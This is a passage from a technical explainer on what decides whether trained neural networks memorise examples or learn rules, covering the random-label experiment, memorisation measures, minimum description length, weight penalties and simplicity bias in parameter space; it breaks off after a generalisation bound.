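# Simple rules or memorised examples: what decides which solution a trained model learns

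## What is the difference between memorising a training set and learning a rule?

In machine learning, engineers collect examples of inputs with their right answers, and an algorithm adjusts a general-purpose function until its outputs match. The finished function may store each answer separately, the way a phone book stores numbers, or it may compute the answers from a rule that covers many of them at once. Its score on the examples is the same either way, but the difference shows on new inputs. Which kind of solution a training procedure will produce is an old question that remains unsettled.

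Learning the English past tense takes both a rule and memorisation. Thousands of verbs follow the rule that turns *jump* into *jumped*, but *went* can't be worked out from *go* and has to be memorised. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) uses these two verbs to illustrate how language models have to do both. Linguists and psychologists have argued about the past tense since 1986, when David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained an early neural network to turn verb stems into past forms.

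### Fitting a list of verbs

A *model* is a function with adjustable numbers called *parameters*. A neural network is a model built from layers of simple arithmetic, with thousands to many billions of parameters. A past-tense network takes a verb $x$ and returns a probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for each candidate past form $y$, where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters. The *training set* is a list of $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, such as (*jump*, *jumped*). The *loss*, or objective, is the number that training minimises. For this kind of task it is usually *cross-entropy*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer, averaged over the training set.

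$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

A right answer with probability 1 costs nothing. At probability 0.5 it costs 0.69, and at 0.01 it costs 4.6.

*Gradient descent* is the standard way to reduce the loss. It starts from random parameters, calculates how the loss would change if each one increased slightly, and moves them all a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. It repeats this process many thousands of times. In practice each step uses only a small batch of examples, which is called *stochastic* gradient descent.

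That formula contains no verbs outside the list. To find out what the model does with other verbs, researchers keep some examples out of training and count the model's mistakes on them. This count is the *test error*, while the count on the list itself is the *training error*. A model *generalises* when its test error is low.

If the list contains only regular verbs, a lookup table with one row per verb gets all of them right, and so does the rule "add *-ed*" (in speech, one of three endings, depending on the verb's last sound). Both put probability 1 on every right answer, so both have a cross-entropy loss of exactly zero, and training on that loss would not move a model from one to the other. They differ on verbs outside the list, such as *spow*, one of the invented verbs that the psychologist Jean Berko used in 1958 to test whether people apply the pattern to words they have never heard.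 The rule returns *spowed*, while the table has no row for *spow*, so whatever it returns is a guess.

If the list includes *go*, the rule alone makes a mistake, because it returns *goed*. The table is still perfect, and so is the rule with a list of exceptions. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, worked with 4,039 English verbs, of which 168 are irregular. A table of all these verbs needs 4,039 rows, while the rule with its exceptions needs one instruction and 168 rows. Some training objectives directly reward the shorter description.

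They trained two learners on 80% of these verbs. One was a program that builds explicit rewrite rules by comparing stems with past forms. It scored 100% on regular verbs it had never seen and 0% on irregular verbs, including those in its training data. The other was a neural network, which scored 99.9% on the regular training verbs and 97.6% on the irregular ones. On new verbs, it scored 98.9% for regulars and 28.6% for irregulars. Its mistakes on irregulars were forms like *throwed*, which a competent speaker who had never heard *throw* would also produce. The two learners had similar overall test accuracy (94.5% and 95.1%), so a single accuracy figure can hide large differences in how models get their answers.

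The 28.6% is a reason not to draw the line between memorising and learning a rule too sharply, because there are small rules even among the exceptions. The network produced *slung* from *sling* without having seen it, apparently because *fling* and *cling* were in the training data.

### Why data alone cannot settle it

A function that adds *-ed* to every verb on the training list and *-oo* to every other English verb fits the training data exactly as well as the real rule. The data therefore can't rule it out, so the learner's *inductive bias* must. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner return one solution over others that fit equally well. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) distinguish a restriction bias, where the learner cannot express the *-oo* function, from a preference bias, where it can express the function but ranks others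 ahead of it.

A learner with no bias of either kind cannot generalise, as a counting argument shows. *7.6 Limitations*, a section of an online AI textbook, sets up the argument with inputs made of $m$ yes-or-no features, which allow $2^m$ different inputs and $2^{2^m}$ ways of labelling them yes or no. With $m = 3$, there are 8 inputs and 256 possible labellings. If the learner sees the right labels for 5 inputs, exactly 8 of the 256 labellings still fit. For each unseen input, 4 of those 8 give "yes" and 4 give "no". If all 8 are equally likely, the training data carry no information about the remaining inputs, and the learner can do no better than memorise the 5 labels and guess the rest at random.

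Results of this kind are called *no-free-lunch theorems*. In the version that Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) discuss in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all possible yes-or-no problems. This average gives every labelling the same weight, and nearly all labellings are patternless noise that nobody would want to learn. Goldblum and colleagues argue that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, so one bias can work for many of them. That seems right, but it leaves open what bias a given learner has and where that bias comes from.

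### The classical answer

For several decades, the standard advice was to get the bias by choosing a family of functions too small to fit every possible set of labels. The advice comes from statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when training error is a reliable guide to error on new data from the same source. If a family can match only a few of the possible labellings of a large training set, it is very unlikely to contain a function that matches the real labels unless that function has captured something true about the data. A family that can match every labelling always contains a perfect fit, so finding one is no evidence that the function has captured anything true.

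One way to measure this flexibility is *Rademacher complexity*. Replace the labels with coin flips $s_1, \dots, s_n$, each either $+1$ or $-1$, find the function $f$ in the family $F$ that agrees with them best, and take the average (written $\mathbb{E}$) over many rounds of flipping:

$$R(F) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{f \in F} \frac{s_1 f(x_1) + \dots + s_n f(x_n)}{n}\right]$$

For functions with outputs of $\pm 1$, a value near 0 means the family can hardly fit noise, so the theory guarantees a small gap between training and test error. A value of 1 means the family fits any noise perfectly, and the theory no longer gives a useful limit on the gap. The *VC dimension*, an older measure, is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way.

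This led to the view that a model able to store arbitrary labels should not be expected to generalise. Farné and colleagues quote a slogan for this view, "generalization begins where memorization ends", which is stronger than the mathematics supports. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the theorems show only that very flexible model families lack a guarantee of generalising that holds for every possible source of data. The belief that such families would in fact do badly was a statistical intuition, though it was widely shared and backed by a lot of experience.

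### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this intuition on image classifiers. They took a standard set of labelled pictures and replaced every label with one drawn at random, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane". They then trained the same networks, with the same settings, on the true labels and on the random ones. Because the random labels follow no rule, a network can beat chance on those training pictures only by memorising their labels.

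The main runs used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. Guessing scores 10%. A larger run used ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes, so guessing scores 0.1%. The table gives accuracy in per cent for runs with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and other explicit aids to generalisation mostly switched off.

| Data and network | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
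|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small Inception | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| CIFAR-10, small AlexNet | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| CIFAR-10, plain network with three hidden layers | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| ImageNet, Inception V3 | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

The networks fitted the random labels with little difficulty, and training took longer by only a small constant factor. They also fitted images of random noise, and did so faster than they fitted real images with random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily towards the 90% of random guessing as the share of random labels grew. So at intermediate levels, the networks learned the remaining pattern and memorised the random labels in the same set of parameters.

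A short construction in the same paper makes the result less surprising. A network with one hidden layer and $2n + d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ distinct inputs of $d$ numbers each. The construction projects the inputs onto a line so that no two land on the same point. It gives each point a hidden unit whose output is zero until just before that point and then rises in a straight line. It then sets the units' output weights from left to right so that each label comes out correct, which is always possible because a unit has no effect on earlier points. For CIFAR-10, with the pictures cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this takes 102,352 weights, while the small Inception network had 1,649,402.

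The experiment ruled out the explanation that a network can express a very wide range of functions but gradient descent only ever reaches a small, well-behaved part of that range. The same training procedure reached functions that fit pure noise, so the reachable part is not small in the sense the theory needs. The network, its size and the optimiser were identical in the two conditions, yet test accuracy was 85.75% in one and 9.78% in the other. Any account of generalisation based only on those ingredients, without the labels, would predict the same result for both. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) write in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?* that training performance could reveal "nothing at all" about test performance.

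Explicit regularisation does not explain why these networks generalise either. With weight decay and cropped copies of the training images, the small Inception network reached 89.05% test accuracy on true labels, only about three points more than without them. On ImageNet, similar techniques raised accuracy by 18 points, but a network trained with two of them, weight decay and dropout (which randomly silences units during training), still fitted 91.18% of the random labels.

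People have read too much into the experiment. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* notes that the VC bounds still hold but are loose. The experiment is also not evidence that networks memorise when the labels are real. Networks trained on the true labels scored 85.75% on pictures they had never seen, which a lookup table could not do, so they must have learned something general, however much they also memorised. Even a network trained on random labels learns something about the pictures, though not about the classes. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) finds that the main directions of variation in the network's parameters line up with those in the data, and that this can speed up later training on a task with real labels.

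Fitting the training data perfectly while still predicting well was not entirely new. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, points out that older methods such as random forests and AdaBoost were already known to do both. The experiment made this combination impossible to dismiss for neural networks, but it did not show which bias leads a network to a good solution when so many bad ones are also available.

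### Three things people mean by "memorise"

Some of the confusion in this area comes from the word "memorise". When Zhang and colleagues write that networks can memorise a dataset, they mean that the networks fit all the training labels. By that definition, a model that has learned the rule "add *-ed*" has memorised *jumped*, just as a lookup table has. Fitting the labels shows that a model has stored individual examples only when no rule links inputs to labels, which is why random labels were a useful test.

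Feldman defines memorisation for a single example, by asking what would change if the example had not been there. Let $p_i^{\text{with}}$ be the probability that a model trained on the whole set gives example $i$ its listed label, and $p_i^{\text{without}}$ the same probability for a model trained on everything except example $i$. The score is

$$\text{mem}(i) = p_i^{\text{with}} - p_i^{\text{without}}$$

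where the probabilities run over the randomness in training. Take *jump* off the verb list and the trained model will still return *jumped*, so the score is about 0. Take *go* off and *went* is gone, so the score is close to 1. *Sling* lands somewhere in between. This is the sense that properly contrasts with learning a rule, because it picks out answers that depend on information specific to one example.

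Feldman also shows that the average score over a training set equals, in expectation, the gap between training and test accuracy. For the small Inception network in the table above, that gives an average score of about 0.14 on the true labels and about 0.90 on the random ones. But the score can miss memorised examples. If *go* is on the list twice, removing one copy changes nothing, so the score drops to 0 even though the model has stored *went*. The score also takes a lot of compute because it means training again without the example, as *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes in comparing it with measures that need less.

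For language models, which produce text one word or word-piece (a *token*) at a time, memorisation usually has another meaning, which is reproducing a passage from the training data word for word. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) lists several formal versions of this definition. Verbatim output is an imperfect test of memorisation, because a model can produce text it never saw and may almost never produce text it has memorised. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues had the language model OLMo 2 32B continue passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data, and it got the next 10 tokens exactly right 7.54% of the time. It did so about a quarter as often on comparable articles written too late to be in the training data. The model cannot have memorised those continuations; they were predictable. Cooper and colleagues therefore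 count a passage as memorised only when the model assigns it a higher probability than it assigns to matched text it never saw. For Llama 3.1 70B and 50-token stretches of books, that threshold went as low as $10^{-27}$. A passage just above that threshold counts as memorised, even though nobody could run the model often enough to see it produced.

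## How can a training objective charge a model for complexity?

A lookup table and a rule that both get every training label right have the same cross-entropy loss, zero. To make training prefer the rule, engineers can add a second term to the objective that grows with the complexity of the model:

$$\text{objective} = \text{fit term} + \text{complexity term}$$

The fit term rewards a right answer on any training example, even one with a random label, so storing another answer never makes the fit worse. The complexity term adds a penalty for storing it. The two terms need a common unit, or the balance between them is arbitrary. The *minimum description length* principle (MDL), which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, measures both in bits.

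### Sending labels to someone who has only the inputs

The standard derivation involves two people. Alice has the training inputs and their labels, Bob has only the inputs, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She first sends a model $H$, which takes $|H|$ bits in a code they agreed on beforehand. She then sends whatever Bob still needs to get from the model's predictions to the actual labels. If $D$ stands for the data, this second message takes $|D:H|$ bits, and the *two-part code* has total length

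$$|H| + |D:H|$$

Claude Shannon's work from 1948 gives the length of the second message. If Alice and Bob share a model that assigns an outcome probability $p$, there is a code that spends $-\log_2 p$ bits on it. An outcome with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 costs 3 bits, and a certain outcome costs nothing. Over all the labels,

$$|D:H| = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_H(y_i \mid x_i)$$

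This is the cross-entropy loss, measured in bits and summed over the examples instead of averaged. Blier and Ollivier (2018) point out in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* that ordinary training therefore already minimises one of the message's two parts. Ordinary training leaves out $|H|$, as if Bob already had the trained model.

Dividing the total by $n$ gives the average loss plus $|H|/n$. The complexity term therefore matters less as the training set grows, so a model that is too complex to minimise the total with a hundred examples can minimise it with a million.

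The two-part code also has a Bayesian reading. For any code in which no codeword is the beginning of another, the *Kraft inequality* states that the values $2^{-|H|}$ add up to at most 1 over all models. They can therefore serve as prior probabilities, meaning how plausible each model is before anyone sees the data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability that the model gives the data:

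$$P(H \mid D) \propto 2^{-|H|} \cdot P(D \mid H)$$

Taking $-\log_2$ of the right-hand side gives $|H| + |D:H|$, so the model with the shortest two-part code is the most probable one under a prior that halves with every extra bit of description. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* describes MDL as a strategy for learning from limited data, and it selects more complex models as more data come in. Using MDL therefore doesn't require believing that the world is simple.

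### A table against a rule

Some invented numbers show how the accounting works. Suppose there are $n$ yes-or-no labels, half of them "yes". A table stores them at 1 bit each, so it costs $n$ bits and leaves nothing to correct. A rule takes 200 bits to write down and is right on 95% of the labels. Once Bob has the rule, the average label costs

$$0.95 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.95} + 0.05 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.05} \approx 0.286 \text{ bits}$$

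A label takes 0.07 bits to encode if it follows the rule and 4.3 bits if it breaks it. On average, the rule saves 0.714 bits per label compared with the table, so it takes about 280 examples to offset the 200 bits needed to describe the rule.

Alice could also send the rule and a list of its exceptions, which would bring the training error to zero. The table below gives the total bits for each option.

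| Examples | Table | Rule, exceptions unexplained | Rule and list of exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 229 | 233 |
| 280 | 280 | 280 | 285 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 486 | 492 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 3,064 | 3,071 |

The last two columns are almost the same. With 1,000 examples there are 50 exceptions. There are about $10^{85}$ ways to choose 50 examples out of 1,000, so identifying the right set takes 282 bits, plus about 10 bits to state that there are 50. Leaving the exceptions unexplained adds 286 bits to the fit term. Bob has to find out which labels break the rule in either case, and this takes about the same number of bits whether it counts as part of the model or as error. The total description length therefore clearly depends on whether the model has the rule, but hardly at all on whether it stores the exceptions.

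Small changes to the set-up can change which option takes fewer bits. If the code for the list is inefficient, with a separate 10-bit address for each exception, the list takes 500 bits, far more than leaving the exceptions unexplained. If each of the 1,000 examples appears ten times in the data, the unexplained exceptions take about 2,864 bits, while the list still takes 292. Storing exceptions saves bits when they recur, as *went* does in English text.

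*Minimum Description Length Hopfield Networks* (Abudy, Lan and colleagues, 2023) applies this kind of accounting to a Hopfield network, which stores patterns and responds to an input with a similar stored pattern. The training images were noisy copies of digits drawn on a grid of 9 by 9 pixels. In the simpler of the paper's two codes, a stored pattern takes 81 bits, one per pixel. Each training image then takes a few bits to name its closest stored pattern, plus 7 bits for every pixel that differs. Storing a one-off image as its own pattern therefore shortens the total description only if the image differs from every other stored pattern in about 12 pixels or more. Networks with a slot for every training image stored the noisy copies almost as they were. With the MDL objective, the number of stored patterns usually matched the number of digits, and the patterns were close to the clean originals.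 The main exceptions were very noisy training sets with many copies of each digit, where some copies no longer resembled the digit they came from.

### What a short description guarantees

Short rules that fit the data also come with a guarantee about new inputs. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, state it for a learner that returns the shortest rule consistent with all $n$ training examples, when the examples are independent draws from one source. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the rule's error rate on new inputs from that source satisfies

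$$\text{error}(H) \le \frac{|H| \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

The proof is short. A rule with a true error rate above $\varepsilon$ gets all $n$ training examples right with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}$. If $\varepsilon$ for each rule is set to the right-hand side of the bound, a particular rule whose true error rate exceeds its $\varepsilon$ has at most a $2^{-|H|}\delta$ chance of fitting the data. By the Kraft inequality, these chances add up to at most $\delta$ over all possible rules.

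For a 200-bit rule that fits 10,000 examples, with $\delta = 0.05$, the bound on the error rate is 1.4%. A table of 10,000 yes-or-no labels needs 10,000 bits, which raises the bound to 69%, worse than the 50% error rate of random guessing. Classical theory got its guarantees by keeping the whole family of functions small, but this bound lets the family include every possible table, provided that the learner returns a function with a short description.

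The bound applies only to inputs from the same source as the training data. Two short rules can agree on nearly all of those inputs and disagree elsewhere, which is how a model can end up with a shortcut.

### Choosing the code

All of this depends on how Alice and Bob write down models, since a suitable code can make any given model short. The most general measure is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given string or computes a given function. Grünwald compares two strings of 10,000 bits. One is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line program can print. The other records coin tosses, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the string itself can print it. The choice of programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages, but for a small dataset that constant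 can be larger than everything else.

No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to go through all strings in order of length and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. That program would be far shorter than a million bits, but by definition no program that short can print that string. Searching directly for the shortest program also fails, because some candidates run forever and no general method can identify them all.

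Practical versions of MDL therefore use more limited codes whose lengths people can calculate, although these codes miss some regularities. The obvious code for a neural network uses 32 bits for every parameter. Blier and Ollivier applied it to CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs from the random-label experiment. The 50,000 training labels take 166,000 bits with no model, while a network that classified 92.9% of the test pictures correctly took more than 428 million bits. By this measure the network is about 2,500 times worse than a table of the labels, although it plainly generalises. Counting parameters at full precision greatly overstates how much a network has stored.

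### Penalties on the size of the weights

The complexity terms in everyday use are much simpler. They add up the sizes of the network's *weights*, the parameters on the connections between its units. The two most common are

$$L_1: \ \lambda \sum_i |w_i| \qquad\qquad L_2: \ \lambda \sum_i w_i^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price. The pull of the L2 penalty on a weight is proportional to the weight's size, so it shrinks large weights most and rarely brings any exactly to zero. The L1 penalty pulls equally hard at every size, so it can push a weight all the way to zero and in effect remove the connection. Weight decay is the L2 penalty, and it can eventually move a network from stored answers to a rule.

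In 1993, Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, showed that the L2 penalty is itself a description length. Suppose Alice and Bob round every weight to steps of width $t$, and expect the weights to follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability of a value $w$ is roughly $t$ times the height of the curve at $w$, so sending it costs

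$$-\ln t + \ln\left(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}\right) + \frac{w^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

in units of about 1.44 bits. The first two terms are the same for every weight, and the third is the L2 penalty. Replacing the bell curve with a distribution that falls off exponentially on both sides of zero gives the L1 penalty.

In this code, every weight has the same precision. Hinton and van Camp called this "a terrible waste of bits", because a network often works just as well with some of its weights rounded very coarsely. A small weight can also have a low penalty while holding a lot of information in its digits. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights 0.1 and 0.02234. The L2 penalty on the second is about a twentieth of the penalty on the first, but the second takes more bits to write as a fraction (1117/50,000 rather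 than 1/10).

In the extreme case, a single weight between 0 and 1 could store 1,000 yes-or-no labels as its binary digits, and the L2 penalty on it would still be at most $\lambda$. Real networks store each weight in 32 bits or fewer, so no single weight can hold all 1,000 labels, but a million weights can each hold a few bits of label data.

Hinton and van Camp proposed penalising precision as well. Their method adds random noise to each weight during training and lets the amount of noise vary. The more noise a weight tolerates, the fewer bits it takes to send. The number of bits changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can reduce it. When Blier and Ollivier tried codes of this type on CIFAR-10, the best took 89,000 bits, about half as many as a table. But the networks that compressed best were small, and they classified new pictures much less accurately than networks with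 ordinary training.

### Charging for the mistakes made while learning

Alice can also avoid sending any weights. In *prequential coding*, she and Bob agree in advance on a network, its random starting weights and a training procedure. She sends the first few labels at full price. Both of them train on those labels, and because they follow the same procedure they end up with identical networks. Alice uses this network to encode the next batch of labels, they both retrain with that batch included, and so on. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) credits the principle to the statistician Philip Dawid, who developed it in 1984. The total cost is

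$$L_{\text{preq}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $\theta_{i-1}$ stands for the parameters after training on the first $i-1$ examples.

Alice encodes each label before the network has trained on it, so memorising the label afterwards doesn't shorten her message. If the labels are random, the network never predicts the next one better than chance, and the message is at least as long as a table of the labels. On the real CIFAR-10 labels, Blier and Ollivier got a total of 45,300 bits, 27% of the table's length, with a network that reached 93.3% accuracy on the test set. Such networks had seemed thousands of times too large to compress the labels.

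At the end, Bob has both the labels and the trained network, so the total number of bits sent must include the bits that describe the model. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, isolate the model's share by subtracting the bits the final network would have needed to encode the same labels. The remainder is the area between the learning curve and its final level. In the invented example, suppose a learner guesses for 280 examples, at 1 bit each, and then acquires the whole rule at once. It uses 0.714 bits more than the final network would on each of the 280 labels, a total of 200 bits, which is the length of the rule. On this account, a simple model is one that the learner picks up from few examples. A model's measured complexity therefore depends on the learner, and *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) notes that a complete description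 would have to include the learning algorithm too.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, calculated this excess for 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different depths and settings. The excess had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test performance. An earlier estimate of the information in the weights had a correlation of 0.25 with the gap in loss and 0.08 with the gap in errors. Some of the 0.92 is built into the method. Every label is new to the network when Alice encodes it, so the prequential losses are effectively estimates of test loss, as *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) observes. Yang and Shi's group also proves that the average excess is at least as large as a description length for the trained parameters, but the proof needs a condition that fails when a network memorises strongly. Prequential coding is therefore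 more convincing as a measure of how well a learner compresses its data than as an exact measure of what a network has stored.

### Six small languages

Abudy, Well and colleagues compared the penalties directly by starting with networks that already solved the task correctly and checking which objectives preserved that solution. The networks predicted the next symbol in randomly generated strings from six *formal languages*, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules.

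- $a^nb^n$: some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s, such as *aaabbb*.
- $a^nb^nc^n$: the same with three letters, which takes two counters.
- Dyck-1: correctly matched parentheses, such as *(())()*.
- Dyck-2: correctly matched parentheses and square brackets, such as *([])[]*. A network has to remember which kind of bracket it opened last, and which before that.
- Arithmetic: nested sums of ones, such as *((1+1)+1)*.
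- Toy-English: sentences from a tiny grammar, such as *dogs think that dogs chase dogs*.

For each language, they had a small "golden" network whose predicted probabilities matched the true ones. Three of these networks came from earlier work, the one for Dyck-1 came from a search with the MDL objective, and they built the other two by hand. All were *recurrent* networks, which read one symbol at a time and carry information forward. They measured $|H|$ as the number of bits needed to list a network's units, its connections and the functions its units compute, with every weight written as a fraction.

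$|H|$ has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in a weight can turn a short fraction into a long one. The first two experiments therefore used a *genetic algorithm*, which repeatedly makes randomly altered copies of networks and keeps those that score better on the objective. In the first experiment, the search started from random networks plus one golden one, and it could change the structure and the weights. In the second, every network started as a copy of the golden one, and only its weights and biases (the constants added to each unit's input) could change. Each search ran with MDL, L1, L2 or no penalty, but the runs without a penalty limited $|H|$ to three times that of the golden network.

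The test sets contained every string up to a certain length, weighted by its true probability. The table shows the percentage by which each final network's test loss exceeded the best possible value. The first number in each cell is for free structure and the second is for fixed structure.

| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a^nb^n$ | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 11.4 / 0.1 | 13.0 / 0.2 |
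| $a^nb^nc^n$ | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 3.2 / 0.0 | 0.6 / 0.1 |
| Dyck-1 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 7.5 / 1.1 | 10.7 / 1.2 | 15.1 / 1.3 |
| Dyck-2 | 2.0 / 0.0 | 16.1 / 2.8 | 21.3 / 11.2 | 12.5 / 19.5 |
| Arithmetic | −0.4 / 0.1 | 1.0 / 0.4 | 1.4 / 5.1 | 7.0 / 21.3 |
| Toy-English | 2.0 / 0.8 | 12.6 / 12.7 | 21.0 / 39.3 | 39.4 / 38.4 |

(The negative value is possible because a finite test set only approximates the language.)

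With free structure, the Dyck-2 network trained with L2 fitted the training strings 5.9% better than the true probabilities do, but was 21.3% worse than the optimum on the test set, because it had fitted chance patterns in the training sample. All six L2 networks in this experiment gave zero probability to some symbol that can occur, which would make the loss infinite, so Abudy and colleagues replaced each zero with $10^{-10}$. The exact size of such gaps therefore means little, since a different constant would have changed the percentages.

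Fixing the structure reduced L1's gap on Dyck-1, Dyck-2 and Arithmetic, and L2's gap on all of the first four languages. Much of L2's gap on those four must have come from the freedom to add units and connections, which L2 penalises only through the size of their weights. But L2's gap grew on Arithmetic and Toy-English. The second experiment also gives the clearest evidence that information can be hidden in small weights. On Dyck-2, the L2 search reduced the sum of squared weights from 35.1 to 29.4, while the network's description grew from 579 to 1,426 bits. The units and connections were the same, so the extra bits were in the digits of the weights and biases.

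MDL did not always keep the perfect network either. With free structure on Dyck-2, it replaced the perfect 579-bit network with a slightly wrong one of 327 bits. This made the model 252 bits smaller and added only about 9 bits of error on the training data. The objective worked as designed, and the perfect network would have needed roughly 29 times as much data to score better. The claim in the paper's abstract that MDL selects perfect solutions over approximations is too strong for this case.

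The third experiment used ordinary gradient descent, starting from golden weights, on the three languages whose golden networks allow it. MDL could not be included. Every run drifted away from the golden network and ended with a slightly higher test loss. On Dyck-1, where the starting network was 0.8% above the optimum, the gap rose to 1.0% with no penalty, 4.4% with L2 and 5.0% with L1. The larger increases occurred because the penalties pulled the weights away from their correct values. Overfitting can't explain them, because both penalised networks also fitted the training data worse than before. Abudy and colleagues report only $\lambda = 1$ for this experiment, and a smaller value might have done less damage.

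These results support using MDL to rank solutions, but only at a very small scale. The golden networks take 113 to 967 bits to describe, and the paper lists a single random seed. Each genetic search ran on 252 processor cores for up to two days, whereas the gradient descent runs finished on a personal computer in under an hour. Because every search started with the correct solution, the experiments tested whether training with a given objective would keep a rule, and they provide little evidence about whether training could find one.

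Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) studied that second problem in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*. They built a description-length objective that has a gradient for the Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The task was to tell whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s, and the test strings were longer than any in training. When they set the weights by hand to carry out the general rule, the objective's value was about 870 bits and the model got every test string right. When they started from random weights and trained on the same objective, gradient descent did not find the rule. The trained network fitted all its training data, but the objective's value was 2.8 million bits, more than 3,000 times higher than for the hand-set weights, and accuracy on the longer strings was 60.4%. Training on cross-entropy alone gave 56.4%.

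## Why do networks favour simple functions when the objective asks only for fit?

In the random-label experiment, the small Inception network reached 85.75% accuracy on new pictures even though its objective had no penalty on complexity. Something else must have kept it away from the many bad solutions that fit the training data equally well. There are two main explanations. Simple functions may take up far more of the space of parameter settings than complex ones, so that almost any search for a good fit ends at a simple function. Alternatively, gradient descent may learn simple and widely shared patterns first, which leaves little error for memorisation to remove. There is good evidence for both, but it is hard to work out how much each contributes.

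### How much of parameter space each function takes up

The *parameter-function map* takes a setting $\theta$ of a network's parameters and returns the function $f_\theta$ that the network computes. Many settings can give the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the parameters but none of the outputs. The probability $P(f)$ that randomly drawn parameters give a function $f$ measures how much of parameter space $f$ occupies.

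A short argument shows that $P(f)$ can't be large for a complex function. Suppose Alice and Bob both know the network's layout and the distribution of its random parameters. In principle they could work out $P(f)$ for every function, and Shannon's code would then let Alice name $f$ in about $-\log_2 P(f)$ bits. The shortest description of $f$, its Kolmogorov complexity $K(f)$, can exceed this by at most a constant $c$, which covers the layout and the distribution. So

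$$K(f) \le -\log_2 P(f) + c \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad P(f) \le 2^{-K(f)+c}$$

Nobody can compute $K(f)$ in general, so Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) replaced it with an approximation, $\tilde K(f)$. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* uses the bound $P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}$, where $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on the function.

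This bound is only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that networks favour simple functions. A network that gave every function the same tiny probability would also satisfy it. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves that the perceptron, which has a single layer, is biased towards functions that give nearly all inputs the same label. For deeper networks, the main evidence is experimental.

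Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each, and one yes-or-no output. Each function can be written as a string of 128 bits, one for each possible input, so there are $2^{128}$ (about $3 \times 10^{38}$) functions. They drew the parameters at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function came up. For $\tilde K$ they used *Lempel-Ziv complexity*, which grows with the number of new "words" that a compression program needs to build the string. Every function that came up often had low complexity. The frequencies fitted a law that gives the $r$-th most common function a probability of about $1/(89r)$. Under this law, the most common function has a probability of about 1%, and the rarest is about 39 orders of magnitude less likely. Ten billion draws can show only roughly the top ten of those orders, and the rest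 is extrapolation.

If training ended at a random setting among those that fit the data, two functions that both fit would still come up in the ratio of their original probabilities, and the simple one would usually win by a huge margin. For a learner that really does sample this way, the bias also gives a guarantee. Let $P(U)$ be the probability that random parameters fit all $n$ training labels. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected error rate $\varepsilon$ on new inputs satisfies

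$$-\ln(1-\varepsilon) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(U)} + \ln\frac{2n}{\delta}}{n-1}$$

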